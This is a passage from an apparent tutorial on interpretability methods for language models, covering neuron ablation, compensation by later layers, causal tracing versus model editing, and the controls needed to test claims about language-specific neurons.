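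Changing a neuron can also affect parts of the residual stream that the neuron never contributed to, because the rescaling step before each layer divides the whole stream by a quantity proportional to its length. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the neuron contributed only the 4. Ablating the neuron leaves (3, 0), with a length of 3, so dividing by the length now turns the first number into 1.0 instead of 0.6.

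### When later layers compensate

Because of backup components, ablation can also underestimate a neuron. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the score of "France", and later neurons respond to its absence by adding 1.4. The score falls by only 0.6. In general,

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect through later layers}$$

which is $-2 + 1.4 = -0.6$ here.

One more run separates the neuron's direct effect from the response of the later layers. This run removes the neuron but holds all later attention and feed-forward outputs at their values from the intact run. The resulting change is the direct effect, and subtracting it from the total gives the later layers' response. That response can also add to the damage, for example when an early neuron helps the model recognise பாரிஸ் and all later processing depends on that recognition.

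Removing neurons in groups helps when the group includes the backup neurons, as the distribution-aware results suggest. But removing larger groups also does more general harm, so a steep rise in damage could mean either that the backups were removed or that the model is breaking down. Checking how removing the same group affects other languages can help to tell these apart.

### Finding a fact and changing it

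Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. Causal tracing locates a fact by corrupting the name in the prompt, then restoring the original activations in one part of the model at a time. If restoring a layer recovers the correct answer, that layer is considered important for the fact. One would expect editing to work best there.

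The tracing results were essentially no help in choosing which feed-forward layer to edit. The layer's position in the model was far more informative. This can happen because an edit does not have to remove the original association. It can add a stronger signal for the new answer at another point, and the residual stream will carry that signal to the output.

Likewise, setting 2,000 language neurons to fixed values can override the process that normally determines the output language without revealing how that process works. Conversely, an attribution score could correctly identify the neurons that cause the model to miss "France" on the Tamil-script prompt, but changing those neurons might still be a poor way to repair the error. The experiment by Shi and colleagues on refusals is consistent with this, since training random neurons worked almost as well as training the safety neurons.

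Localisation and repair therefore need separate tests. Patching only the suspected neurons tests an explanation of the error. To evaluate a repair, one would check that it also works for Berlin and Madrid and does not change correct answers.

### Controls for a sound test

No study described here combines all the controls that the results call for. A convincing test of language-specific neurons would include the following:

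- **Matched random sets.** They should match the selected neurons in number, layer and size of output, with enough draws to estimate the variation. With 19 random sets, a selected set that is no different from them has a one in 20 chance of doing the most damage.
- **Neurons selected for other languages.** These are a stricter control than random neurons, because they have passed the same selection.
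- **The same questions in every language.** Translations of one test separate the language from the subject matter. Falls in accuracy should be measured from the level of guessing.
- **Separate texts for selection, tuning and testing.** The number of neurons and the replacement value belong to the tuning stage. The final texts should also come from another source, so that a neuron for Wikipedia style does not pass as a neuron for Chinese.
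- **Several replacement values.** Zero, the average over other languages and values from real prompts should agree on which language suffers. If only one of them gives a selective effect, the effect may depend on an unusual activation.
- **Separate measures of language and content.** For written answers, one measure should record which language the model used and another whether the answer was right, with a translation of off-target answers before grading.
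- **Changes in both directions.** Patching should both remove "France" from the English run and restore it in the Tamil-script run, with matching token positions.

The key quantity for a claim about one language is an interaction. Suppose removing the selected neurons lowers Tamil accuracy by 12 points and English accuracy by 5, while removing matched random neurons lowers them by 4 and 3. The damage specific to Tamil is $(12 - 4) - (5 - 3) = 6$ points. The interval around this estimate has to include variation between random sets as well as between questions. If it includes zero, the 12-point fall is not good evidence of a Tamil-specific effect.
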